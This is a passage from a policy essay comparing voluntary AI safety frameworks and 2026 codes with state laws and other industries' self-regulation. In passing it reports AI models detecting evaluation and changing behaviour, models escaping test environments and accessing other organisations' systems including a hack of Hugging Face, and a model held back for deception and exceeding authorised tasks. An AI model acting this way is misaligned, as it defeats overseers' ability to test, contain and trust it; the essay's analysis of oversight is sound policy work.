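4. Senior managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

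Anthropic's original policy, which METR quotes, loosely copied the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter precautions. Anthropic first applied the third level in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its tests had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold for helping to make weapons, but Anthropic could no longer rule that out. The framework therefore made the company take precautions before it had proof of danger.

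Every step depends on the company's own judgment. Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers, so two careful people could disagree about whether a model has reached one. Tests can also miss abilities, and Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. The managers who judge the safeguards usually want to release the model.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the first version, the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. The scores measure only what companies wrote, and few young industries would do well by the standards of nuclear power. But it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague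 framework.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to President Biden, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, help outsiders report security flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The last two commitments were to study AI's risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

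Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The original commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others already released. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing one, so it could apply to companies well behind the leaders.

In 2023, the British government also asked leading AI developers to publish their safety policies, and it released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* alongside the request. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish theirs by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined them later.

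The Seoul commitments were more demanding than those made to Biden. Companies had to name thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and promise not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below them. However, each company chose its own thresholds.

### The codes of 2026

In May 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group that could oversee the testing of powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed the report as recognition that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The executive order that followed in June made the pre-release review voluntary.

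The accord of September 29 is a voluntary code too. It also goes by the name White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI. The document is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

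1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The controls should also stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

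"Should" is weaker than "must", but the signatories say that they commit to these steps. The missing details matter more than this wording. The passages quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) call for "robust" controls without defining the term. The external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore approve a weak control that works as designed, much as Responsible Care's auditors could approve a good system for managing modest goals.

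None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a rule for when a company must delay a model. The accord specifies no penalty for breaking it and does not require companies to publish their audits. The board committee would learn of a failed audit, but the public might not.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber and colleagues. Within days he also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead American AI efforts (Clark, 2026, *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord*). Leading those efforts is a different job from checking whether six companies keep their promises, and a body that did both might be reluctant to slow a company down.

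The accord's clause on hacking responds to incidents that have already happened. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. A promise to test models before release would not have prevented these incidents, because they happened during testing. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments here because its controls apply during training as well as after release.

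In other respects the accord asks for less than the earlier codes did.

| | 2023 White House commitments | 2024 Seoul commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Test models before release and protect their weights | Set risk thresholds and stop if risks cannot be kept below them | Set up internal controls, audits and a board committee |
| Role of outsiders | Independent experts do some of the testing | Each company explains what role, if any, outsiders have | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
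| What companies must publish | Reports on models' capabilities and limitations | The framework and information about how they apply it | Nothing |
| Stated penalty | None | None | None |

The 2026 accord is also less definite about future regulation than the 2023 commitments. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The accord says only that it "may make sense" to codify its steps over time.

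In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start", according to Duball. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The accord's benefit may therefore come mainly from the audits, if the auditors get enough access and companies act on the findings.

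AI companies plan to model a self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, on FINRA. Unlike a broker under FINRA, an AI company that disliked the authority's rules could leave, unless a law made membership compulsory. The newest voluntary code, the Dumfries House Principles, dates from December 2026, so companies have had no time to keep or break it.

### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

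The most thorough check on the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which Jennifer Wang and colleagues published in August 2025. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models or ran a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question if those documents showed it had done what it promised.

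The 16 companies scored an average of 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Membership itself probably raised their scores, because some questions were about whether companies shared information through a forum. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the 2026 accord.

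Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. But a zero meant only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of protection. Companies had not promised to publish their security practices, and may have good reasons to keep them secret. Some signatories also did little model development, so they had few weights to protect.

The scores may be too generous in other ways. On a yes-or-no question, a token effort earns the same point as a serious one. Companies also get credit for things they would have done anyway, such as research that improves their products. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months of making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it. Without such reports, the 53% measures how much companies disclosed about their good practices, but not how much the commitments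 improved those practices.

### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

The promise to publish a framework is easier to check. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, 12 have published one. These include most of the leading American developers, so the 12 cover a larger share of the risk than their share of the signatories. xAI had published only a draft by the February 2025 deadline. It released a new model, Grok 4, that July, before finishing its framework in August.

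It is harder to tell whether companies have followed the frameworks they published. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published no safety report on it until weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public promises. The commitments required companies to be open about how they applied their frameworks but set no deadline for reporting on each model, so both sides could cite them.

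Published policies can also leave out what happens inside a company. Duball reports that The New York Times saw emails showing that OpenAI executives had asked for faster model testing and that the company had not added suitable security checks. Staff had raised security concerns months before an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A review of OpenAI's published policies would probably have missed these problems.

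### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

A company can avoid breaking its framework by changing it first. Some revisions are reasonable, because tests and risks change quickly and an outdated rule can waste effort. But several have loosened promises that were about to become harder to keep.

In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal the weights. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, since few companies in any industry could stop such a thief, but Anthropic dropped it before ever having to release a model under it.

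In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are reasonable as written, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

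Anthropic went further in February 2026. The third version of its policy dropped its original promise to stop training more capable models, whatever its rivals did, if it could not make them safe enough. The policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it would delay development if it were leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also promised to publish regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

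Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by arguing that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors kept going. He has a point, since the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its customers and staff. It is also more honest for a company to publish a promise it can keep than one it expects to break.

But a promise that depends on what rivals do gives the least careful company influence over everyone else's standards. Each company can also easily convince itself that its rivals are less careful. Anthropic's new condition is hard to apply when several companies are close together, because none of them is clearly leading. The Seoul commitments contained no exception for competition, so anyone who judged these companies only by their latest frameworks would overstate how well they had kept their word.

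### The model that OpenAI held back

The best recent evidence that a voluntary standard can restrain a company came on September 28, 2026, the day before the accord. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

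OpenAI gave up a major release in a very competitive market, which a company whose standard was only for show would not do. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Rugaber and colleagues report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

OpenAI also had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was already facing criticism and a lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident, so another failure would have been especially damaging. The loss to OpenAI also turned out to be limited, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case shows that a company will follow its own standard when doing so means a delay of weeks and also protects its business. A standard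 that required a year's delay for a risk that mainly threatened other people would be a much harder test.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside review can show whether a company's safety claims are sound, even when the company has broken no rule. In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions.

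METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

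Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critic see unpublished evidence. METR helped invent frontier AI frameworks, so it had no obvious reason to make one look bad. But METR's findings mean Anthropic could be keeping its current promises and still have too little protection for more capable models. If the risk is low mainly because of what the models cannot yet do, the case that they are safe weakens as they become more capable.

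## Have voluntary AI frameworks delayed, capped or led to law?

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR called the frameworks it had proposed a first step that worried companies could take by themselves, and predicted that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks. "Responsible scaling policy" is Anthropic's name for its own framework, but in 2023 people used it for all of them. Both sides in the argument that followed wanted governments to legislate, but they disagreed about whether frameworks would help.

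### The 2023 dispute

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped refine the idea of voluntary frameworks, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that they would make effective regulation more likely. He thought they would show legislators what companies already did, which could inform or justify a legal requirement. They would also give people practice with procedures that many kinds of law would need, and make it respectable to say that AI calls for serious precautions. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations if he had expected frameworks to make regulation harder. He admitted that he was not a policy expert, and that he had mostly seen people propose frameworks where the likely alternative was less action.

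Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards and studied nuclear safety rules, expected frameworks to do harm by default. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (Campos, 2023), he objected that the frameworks did not specify an acceptable level of risk, so a company could pass its own tests without showing that its models were safe. The word "responsible" would reassure people anyway. He wanted companies to rename the frameworks "Voluntary Safety Commitments", state that governments should not adopt them as public policy, and publish them alongside the rules the companies thought would be sufficient. A reader who replied to Christiano worried that companies would lobby governments to turn their own frameworks into law.

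These predictions are compatible, because frameworks could bring a law sooner and also make it weaker. In the break-even model, that combination can do net harm.

### Three state laws

California came close to passing a strict law before most companies had published a framework. In 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, include a way to shut down their models, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it targeted the largest models regardless of how they were used. He did not argue that voluntary frameworks had made it unnecessary.

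A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". According to CalMatters, the bill mainly requires large developers to write, implement and publish a frontier AI framework. They must also report on each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

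New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed in July 2026 and was the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Fines there can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

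So voluntary commitments have become legal requirements at least once. Anthropic (2026) says that voluntary frameworks helped to inform the laws in California and New York, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise describes them as a foundation for regulation. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but the laws clearly resemble the frameworks, since California, New York and Illinois all require the kind of document that METR proposed in 2023. It is less certain that the frameworks sped up the laws. California's legislature had been ready to act in 2024, and Newsom then asked a group of experts what a better bill would contain. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, instead said he acted because Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation.

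### Do the laws ask for more than companies had promised?

They ask for somewhat more, mostly in reporting and outside checks.

| Duty | Did the 2023 or 2024 codes include it? | States that have made it law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | California, New York, Illinois |
| Report serious incidents to government by a deadline | No | California, New York, Illinois |
| Protect employees who report dangers | No | California, Illinois |
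| Hire an independent auditor every year | No, though companies promised some outside testing | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Keep risk below a level set by government | No | None |

A law could add most in the last row, but legislators have repeatedly backed away from it. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's SB 53. The final version of SB 53 also left out a requirement for annual independent audits, which the bill tracker LegiPlex still listed in an August 2025 summary.

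Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of frameworks with METR and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, had hoped that legislators would treat voluntary practice as a floor. But in *Responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), he writes that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause when conditions are dangerous. His explanation is that officials care a great deal about what is feasible without slowing the industry, so they find it much easier to require what companies already do.

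That is a ceiling in political practice, which supports Campos more than Christiano. But the ceiling is not fixed, because Illinois required the audits that California had dropped. The White House accord promised external auditors nearly three months later, so in this case the voluntary code followed the law. Frameworks are also only one possible reason for the weak laws. Companies lobbied against SB 1047 and would presumably have done so without a framework.

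The laws' most useful addition may be that they penalise a company for breaking its own commitments. But a company can avoid the penalty by promising less, and California lets it change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its ambitions out of the document the law covers. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, while its better-known scaling policy remains voluntary.

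Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training dangerous models in February 2026, nearly two months after SB 53 took effect. The law may not have caused this, since Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. One of his reasons was that he felt enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed the next threshold, because the old policy could have forced Anthropic to pause if it found otherwise. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. A law that attached the same consequence to a company's own tests would create the same pressure, so it would need outside testers.

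### The European code of practice

The European Union passed a binding law first and wrote the code afterwards. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure their models, but says little about how. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice, with advice from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is a form of co-regulation:

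1. A developer can sign the code, and the Commission then mainly checks whether it is following it.
2. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.
3. The Commission can fine either one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code's safety chapter requires a framework, as the Seoul commitments did. It also requires a report on each model to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, outside evaluation. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it set in advance. That is closer to a duty to stop than anything in the three state laws, although the company still chooses the criteria.

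Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta still has to obey the act and may face more questions about how it complies, whereas a company that stays out of an ordinary voluntary code escapes its rules.

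The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. As of early December, it does not seem to have fined any developer under these rules. Four months is too short to judge, because the Commission's cases are slow. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, came two years after it opened the case.

Much of the code's content came from company frameworks, but they did not lead to the act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy nearly weakened the act by proposing self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models underlying products such as ChatGPT. The European Parliament resisted, and the act kept the binding rules. If the three governments had succeeded, Europe might now have a similar code without fines to enforce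 it.

### Australia's change of mind

In September 2024 the Australian government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard and, on the same day, began consulting on mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses. In December 2025 it shelved the mandatory guardrails and said it would rely mainly on existing laws. In November 2026 it announced mandatory rules.

Australia announced a law a little over two years after its voluntary standard. But the government had considered binding rules from the start, so the standard may have taken the place of a law during that time. The law is still only an announcement, and Australia has already abandoned one plan for mandatory rules.

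### The accord and the Warner bill

The clearest case of suspected delay dates from September 29, 2026, the day Trump and the six companies signed the accord. That same day, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Its sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast-track procedure that any one senator can stop. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

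The coincidence is weak evidence that the accord caused the block, because AI legislation was already in trouble in the Senate. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had reported on September 11 that senators were divided over how far to go. A week later the AI Emergency Button Act failed in the same way as Warner's bill, although its sponsor, John Kennedy, was a Republican (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Talks on a broader bill had stalled by the morning of the signing, as *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported before dawn in Washington.

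The day after the accord, Cruz also blocked a bill that had little to do with it. The bill, from his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) recounts. Trump's position also predated the accord. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Warner's bill would have needed Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

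The accord could still have had an effect. Senators may have known for some time that it was coming, and in Egorov and Harstad's model, expecting self-regulation is enough to make a government wait. The prospect of legislation could also have influenced the accord. In mid-September senators were discussing a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models, which gave companies a good reason to sign something milder.

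Statements by legislators would be better evidence of delay than dates. In 1994 Arthur Levitt and John Dingell said publicly that they would wait to see what the derivatives dealers did. If senators begin to cite the accord as a reason to wait, the evidence that it has delayed law will be much stronger. They will have an opportunity in 2027, when companies will have hired auditors but the audits will have no deadline, so a senator who wants to see the results before voting could wait a long time.

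### Would a federal law lower the ceiling?

Most serious proposals in Congress combine new federal duties with preemption of state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In return, leading developers would have faced an audit every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and an AI safety group said the plan did too little about advanced AI.

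In July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced part of this draft as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance (2026), in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The sponsors want uniform national standards rather than differing state rules. The Senate draft went further in both regulating AI and limiting the states. It proposed a duty of care and a power to block models, but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

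| | State laws | June House draft | FRONTIER Act | September Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly in Illinois, none in California or New York | Every six months | Yes | Not the main feature |
| Power to block a model | No | Not the main feature | Not in the sponsors' summary | Yes |
| Effect on state law | – | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Uniform national standards | Overrides state AI laws |

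None of these proposals is simply weaker than current state law. The audits would improve on the laws of California and New York, and they would cover developers everywhere. The wider coverage would add less than it seems to, because developers sell the same models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect already created a national standard.

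The harm comes from the protections states could no longer add. As an invented example, suppose state laws would protect people by 50 units this year, 60 next year, 70 the year after and 80 from then on, while a federal law would give a constant 65. Over three years the federal law comes out 15 units ahead. It loses that lead in the fourth year and falls another 15 units behind every year after that. A three-year freeze could therefore be worth accepting if states could catch up quickly when it ended, while a permanent one would leave people less protected. Even a short freeze could do harm if it came at the wrong time. Illinois's audits are due to start in January 2028, so a three-year freeze that began in 2027 could block them before the first one took place.

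Voluntary frameworks could also become a ceiling if publishing one limits a developer's liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have shielded developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused those harms intentionally or recklessly. Most leading developers already publish such documents, so the bill would have protected them for little extra effort. It does not seem to have become law.

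Preemption has made little progress in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to that year's defence bill also failed. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There is no sign that either chamber had passed the FRONTIER Act or the Senate draft by early December. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again.

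### How far do lessons from other industries apply?

Few companies build the most capable AI models, so one code can easily cover them all. Malhotra and colleagues found that codes reduce support for a law most when they have such broad coverage. The nuclear industry offers a more hopeful comparison, because it also has few companies and an accident at one could hurt them all. But nuclear utilities mostly did not compete for customers when they founded INPO, while AI companies are racing each other. Karnofsky believes some developers close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. As the economy comes to depend on AI, governments may also find it as hard to shut the industry down as to close the banks, which would give each company less reason to police the others.

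Delay also does more harm when a technology changes quickly. The European carmakers' agreement took up most of a decade, but cars remained much the same kind of product throughout. In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next major capability thresholds within two years, which is about when Illinois's first audits are due. Rapid change can also make laws obsolete. SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing. Voluntary codes are easier to update than laws, but they are also easier to loosen.

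Many of the laws in earlier sections followed a disaster, such as Bhopal, the spinach outbreak or the 2008 financial crisis. With AI, the disaster that persuades legislators might be irreparable. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year without any rules, and a law would cut this to 0.2%, then a law that takes five years to arrive leaves a total risk of about 6% over ten years. If a voluntary code doubles the wait, it must keep the yearly risk below 0.6% for all ten years to do better, which is half the reduction the law would achieve. Christiano guessed that a very good framework could cut the risk tenfold, which would easily pass this test. Campos would reply that nobody can show that any existing framework passes it.

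The comparison with other industries is weakest here. British researchers could measure salt in urine and see that progress had slowed. Campos notes that American nuclear regulators expect a reactor design to limit core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the best plants are far safer than that. Engineers can estimate such odds because they know how reactors fail, but AI developers have no comparable figure. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

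This uncertainty may also explain why the state laws are weak. Legislators may have required companies to publish frameworks because nobody could tell them what level of safety to demand, in which case the laws could become stricter as testing improves. The uncertainty also makes it harder for governments to strike the usual bargain with industry. The European Commission could threaten to legislate if cars still emitted more than 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008, but no government can yet write such a target for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Governments can only tie the threat of a law to things they can check, such as whether an auditor has reported by a given date.

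## What happened when advocates refused to endorse a code?

A government can threaten to legislate if a code fails, but an advocacy group can often do little more than withhold its approval. In most of the cases below, the code went ahead anyway, and the groups that refused to endorse it waited years for what they had asked for. The clearest success was in Bangladesh, where unions and campaigners had drafted a binding agreement before a disaster made companies willing to sign one.

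These cases are not a random sample, because groups that announced their reasons for refusing left more of a record than groups that quietly declined to sign a code. In most cases, disasters, lawsuits or student protests also affected the outcome.

| What advocates rejected | What they wanted | Did it go ahead? | Rules five to ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| US apparel agreement, 1998 | A living wage, and monitors that companies did not choose | Yes | No general US duty on brands to ensure decent conditions at foreign suppliers |
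| Companies' own safety schemes in Bangladesh, 2012–13 | Binding commitments and published inspections | Yes, alongside a binding accord | Binding accord still in force |
| Alcohol pledges in England, 2011 | Measurable targets, and action on price, availability and promotion | Yes | Minimum prices in Scotland and Wales, but not England |
| US facial recognition code, 2015 | Consent before companies identify people | Yes, as recommendations | No federal law, but more state laws |
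| Partnership on AI, 2020 | More influence over companies, and bans on some technologies | Yes | EU AI Act, with partial bans |
| Draft EU code for AI developers, 2025 | Protection for access to reliable information | Yes | Too early to say |

### The American apparel agreement

In August 1996, President Clinton brought clothing companies, unions and campaign groups together in the Apparel Industry Partnership. Campaigners had recently revealed that children in Honduras were making clothes endorsed by the television personality Kathie Lee Gifford. In November 1998, some of the partnership's members agreed to create the Fair Labor Association (FLA), which would accredit monitors to check factories against a code of conduct. The code banned forced and child labour, limited the working week to 60 hours and recognised workers' right to organise. Companies that complied could advertise the FLA's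 approval, as Multinational Monitor's *Sweating a Labor Rights Deal* (1998) explains.

Two unions refused to sign, the clothing workers' union UNITE and the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union. So did the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which represents religious investors. The agreement provided for a study of wages but did not commit companies to paying a living wage, which the Interfaith Center's David Schilling called "a moral issue" in United Methodist News Service's *Partnership agreement falters on wage issue* (1998). UNITE also objected that companies would choose and pay their own monitors, pick the factories to inspect and leave out up to 95% of their sites. UNITE had not opposed the project from the start. Its president had called the draft code "unprecedented" the year before, according to Elliott and Freeman (2004), in *White Hats or Don Quixotes?*

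The association went ahead without the refusers, though it did not release its first monitoring reports until 2003. More than 150 universities had joined by mid-2001 because companies made clothes with their logos. United Students Against Sweatshops, a campaign group that UNITE had helped to build, thought the association was too weak. When the association rejected the group's requested changes, the students announced a rival body in October 1999, the Worker Rights Consortium, which allowed no companies on its board (Carroll and Chang 2008, *Monitoring Factories Around the Globe*). By June 2001 the consortium had more than 80 universities, some of which belonged to both bodies.

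The students won disclosure of factory locations, which UNITE's refusal alone had not achieved. Major brands had refused to name their subcontractors, calling the information a trade secret. Twelve days before the students announced their rival consortium, Nike gave in to pressure from them and several universities and disclosed the locations of 41 factories. But when Brown and the University of Oregon joined the consortium, Nike ended a hockey equipment contract with Brown and its donations to Oregon.

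### What the groups that stayed achieved

The International Labor Rights Fund, which campaigns for workers in poorer countries, endorsed the 1998 agreement after a very close vote. Its board president, former US labor secretary Ray Marshall, urged members "not to let the perfect be the enemy of the good". The International Labor Rights Fund (1998) explained that the majority wanted someone to represent workers' interests inside the new association.

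Maquila Solidarity Network's *Codes Update* (2002) reports that the association's board changed its monitoring rules in April 2002. The association would select the factories and hire the monitors instead of the companies, and all its audits would be unannounced. It would also publish summaries of what monitors found and how companies responded. The proposal to publish these summaries reportedly came from the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, which had signed the agreement and stayed on the board. The Fair Labor Association's *2005 Annual Public Report* (2005) confirms that the association was choosing the monitors and making unannounced visits by then.

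These changes met UNITE's objection to company-chosen monitors, but not its demand for a living wage, and the association still did not name the factories on its website. The credit is hard to divide between the groups that stayed and those that left. The insiders could draft and vote on proposals, but the companies also faced a new rival, and critics had embarrassed them by exposing weak audits. Elliott and Freeman mention a leaked audit that found violations of Vietnamese labour law at Nike's suppliers, and a study that found another firm's audits biased towards management.

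The unions' refusal probably did not keep them from getting a law. Elliott and Freeman point out that American campaigners could not get their own government to improve conditions in foreign factories directly, so they had to put pressure on companies or work through trade rules.

### The binding accord in Bangladesh

In February 2010 a fire at a sweater factory in Dhaka killed 21 workers. That April, four labour rights groups published a list of safety measures for the brands that bought from Bangladesh, including expert inspections and public reports. *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, recounts what followed. Both organisations took part in the negotiations, so it gives the campaigners' side.

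Meetings with companies and factory owners in 2010 produced little. Gap helped write an agreement during 2011 but would not sign it, and in October 2012 it announced its own safety programme. PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, had helped negotiate the 1998 apparel agreement when it was called Phillips-Van Heusen. It signed the new agreement in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo followed in September. The agreement needed four major buyers to take effect, but no others would join.

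A fire at the Tazreen factory in November 2012 killed more than 110 people. The next month Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros proposed a separate programme that did not guarantee public inspection reports and had no binding way to settle disputes. Unions and campaigners were willing to combine the two plans only if the result followed certain principles. On April 24, 2013, five days before a meeting to discuss this, the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people.

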